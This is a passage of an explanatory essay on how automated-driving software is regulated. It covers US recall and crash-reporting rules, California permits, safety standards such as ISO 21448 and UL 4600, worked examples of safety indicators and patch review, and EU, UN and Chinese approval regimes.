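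Consumer Reports' *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* supports mandatory reporting. NHTSA's crash-reporting order expires in 2028, but the agency plans to turn it into a regulation. That will give critics another chance to ask for mileage data.

### California's narrower penalties

California requires a permit before a company can test or operate driverless cars. According to Freedom Bunker (2026), rules that the state's DMV adopted on 28 April 2026 allow the department to restrict part of a driverless service and police to cite a company for its cars' traffic violations.

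The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits in 2023. In November 2026, it barred Waymo from freeways but let it continue on surface streets, where the evidence for its safety was much stronger. A regulator may act sooner if it doesn't have to shut down a whole service. Waymo must convince the department that its correction works before its cars can return to freeways. Public accounts of the order don't include a required failure rate, so it isn't clear what would count as proof.

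### Proposals to change recall law

Musk objected in 2023 that "recall" was the wrong word for an over-the-air update. The car site Ecoloauto reported that, after NHTSA opened the school bus query, Waymo said it favoured further discussion of recall procedures for updatable self-driving software. Neither appears to have published a detailed alternative.

Congress has mostly considered the problems of recalling privately owned cars. The House Energy and Commerce Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 7389* (2026) would have NHTSA try to increase the share of recalled vehicles that get repaired, and would let owners choose electronic notices. Neither measure would change much for a company that can update its whole fleet in a few days. Ratchet+Wrench's *House Advances Motor Vehicle Modernization Act of 2026 for Full Vote* reports that the committee sent the bill to the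 full House.

Nothing would be lost by exempting such fleets from sending letters to owners, but exempting them from filing would remove much of what the public knows about why driving software fails. A more useful reform would keep the filings and require them to include test results and failures per encounter.

### Standards that test the developer's own claims

Two voluntary standards require more of this evidence. ISO 21448 classifies scenarios as known or unknown and as safe or unsafe. It requires a developer to decide before release how much risk is acceptable. The developer then sets a validation target, such as a distance the vehicle must drive without dangerous behaviour.

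Under ISO 21448, developers can evaluate unknown scenarios with long road tests and simulations that combine conditions at random. They can't prove they have found every hazard, so they have to argue that the remaining risk is acceptable. The standard also requires them to plan field monitoring before release. Once the vehicles are in service, developers must look for hazards they missed, assess the risk and decide how to respond. The standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk, and no US regulator has to approve the level a developer chooses.

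A newer document, ISO/PAS 8800, extends such duties to machine learning. Abbaspour and colleagues base their dataset requirements on it, which could help engineers trace a failure in service back to a gap in the training data.

UL 4600, a US standard that Koopman helped write, requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it. Waymo already maintains a safety case. The standard also requires safety performance indicators, measurements that can show that a claim in the safety case is false. An average crash rate can keep improving even when one of those claims fails.

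Suppose a developer claims that its cars illegally pass a stopped school bus at most once in 10,000 required stops. The indicator is the number of illegal passes divided by the number of required stops. If the fleet makes 5,000 required stops a week, the developer should expect no more than two illegal passes in four weeks.

The developer might set the threshold at six passes in four weeks. If the claim is true, the fleet would reach that threshold by chance less than 2 percent of the time. If a bad release increased the failure rate to one in 1,000, the fleet would reach six passes in a little over a week on average.

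At that point, the developer has to treat the claim as false. It could keep cars away from school bus routes while engineers look for the cause and prepare a patch. After the patch, the fleet would have to make about 30,000 required stops without an illegal pass to support the original claim with 95 percent confidence. That would take six weeks of normal service, or longer if the restrictions stayed in place. Simulation and staged tests could provide some of the evidence sooner.

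Waiting for six illegal passes puts crossing children at risk, so the developer could add an earlier indicator by counting how often the software classifies a waiting car as obstructing the bus, even if the car stays still. This count could have exposed the fault in Waymo's August 2025 release before any waiting car drove on.

The developer also has to count the stops independently of the driving software. On East Oltorf Street, the ADS did not detect that the bus had its signals on. A count based on the ADS's detections would have left out both the stop and the violation, so the software's failure would have made the indicator look better. Counting from bus cameras or from recordings labelled later would avoid this.

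### Approval before release in Europe and China

The EU's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles uses type approval, in which an authority reviews the manufacturer's safety case, audits how the manufacturer manages safety and tests the vehicle before sale. The regulation lists traffic situations to cover and suggests a limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation. At 25 mph, that is one per 250 million miles, a rate far too low for a developer to demonstrate through test drives alone. Manufacturers also have to monitor the vehicles in service and report safety problems to the authorities.

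UN Regulation 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates in countries that apply it, including EU members. A manufacturer needs a certified process for identifying software versions, assessing the effects of each update and recovering safely if installation fails. If an update affects a property that an authority has approved, the manufacturer needs the authority's agreement before releasing it. These requirements make it harder to release a careless update, but a well-documented patch can still fail on the road.

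On 24 June 2026, the UN's vehicle regulation forum approved a global technical regulation for automated driving, with support from the United States, China, the EU and Japan, Covington reports. It combines a safety case and tests with in-service monitoring, so manufacturers have to compare their earlier claims with what their vehicles do. NHTSA would have to write its own rule before the regulation became US law. The UN also prepared a parallel regulation for countries that use type approval. UN regulations normally take at least six months to enter into force after countries receive formal notice, so a regulation adopted in June could not have applied by the end of November.

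China's industry ministry and market regulator tightened control of over-the-air updates in February 2025, requiring manufacturers to register them and to get approval for those that add or change automated driving functions. They also prohibited manufacturers from using updates to hide defects, so a patch for a safety defect has to go through the recall system. A mandatory national standard for software updates has applied to new vehicle types since 1 January 2026 and overlaps substantially with UN Regulation 156.

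### Whether to require behaviour in advance

Some in the industry, as well as its critics, want behavioural requirements stated before release. Morgan Lewis' *AVIA Publishes Federal Policy Framework for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) reports that the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association wants a federal standard with basic driving tests and a mandatory safety case. Manufacturers would still certify the results themselves. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill in Congress, would also require a safety case, according to Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

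The Center for Auto Safety (2026) argues that without regulation, car makers usually charge extra for life-saving technology. But it objects to the SELF DRIVE Act's "broad and unnecessary assertion of federal authority". After investigating two fatal crashes, NTSB asked NHTSA in March 2026 to regulate driver assistance. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that an association of independent truckers wants "rigorous oversight, not assumptions".

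The best argument for a common test is that some requirements are known before any collision, such as stopping for school buses and staying out of closed lanes. A common test would also make every developer check for a failure that one of them had discovered.

NHTSA has accepted part of this argument. In June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary programme, noting that few companies would have joined and that safety advocates considered it too weak. It is now working on "behavioral competencies" with objective tests. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that officials hope to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. Until then, NHTSA will keep relying on recalls and enforcement.

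One argument for regulating automated driving by its results is that good driving is hard to write down as rules. Elluswamy makes this point about training Tesla's software, and it applies to regulation too. Waymo also pointed to results, comparing its cars with human drivers to defend its record around school buses. Outcome-based rules let a developer choose how to achieve a low injury rate, and they cover dangers that no official has thought of. But a car with a good average record may still fail every time it meets a certain rare situation, and measuring a death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles of driving.

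Fixed tests have a different weakness because a developer can train its software on a test it knows in advance. A pass may then prove little, as the planner that failed when researchers removed the cones shows. NHTSA's plan calls for tests that are "objective, practicable, and repeatable", according to the Office of Management and Budget's summary, and the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wants manufacturers to know "with certainty" whether they comply. To make training on the test harder, regulators could publish the rule and the range of conditions but choose the exact scenes themselves. That would be fairly easy under type approval but harder to fit with self-certification. The plan also includes measures to track safety outcomes, so NHTSA may end up using both approaches.

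Reviewing every patch could also delay urgent corrections. Suppose a fault injures someone every 10 million miles and the fleet drives 2 million miles a week. During a four-week review, the fault would cause 0.8 injuries on average. If one patch in 20 contained a regression that would injure ten people, a review that caught every regression would prevent an average of 0.5 injuries per patch, fewer than the delay would cause.

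That changes if the developer can restrict driving during the review. A limit that prevents 90 percent of dangerous encounters would reduce injuries during those four weeks to 0.08. Delay also does less harm when an update adds a feature or replaces a method that already works. Waymo's August 2025 release changed how its cars predicted other road users' intentions, and nothing in the recall filing suggests it was an urgent correction. A rule could therefore require independent tests before such releases, but allow emergency patches immediately and require checks afterwards.
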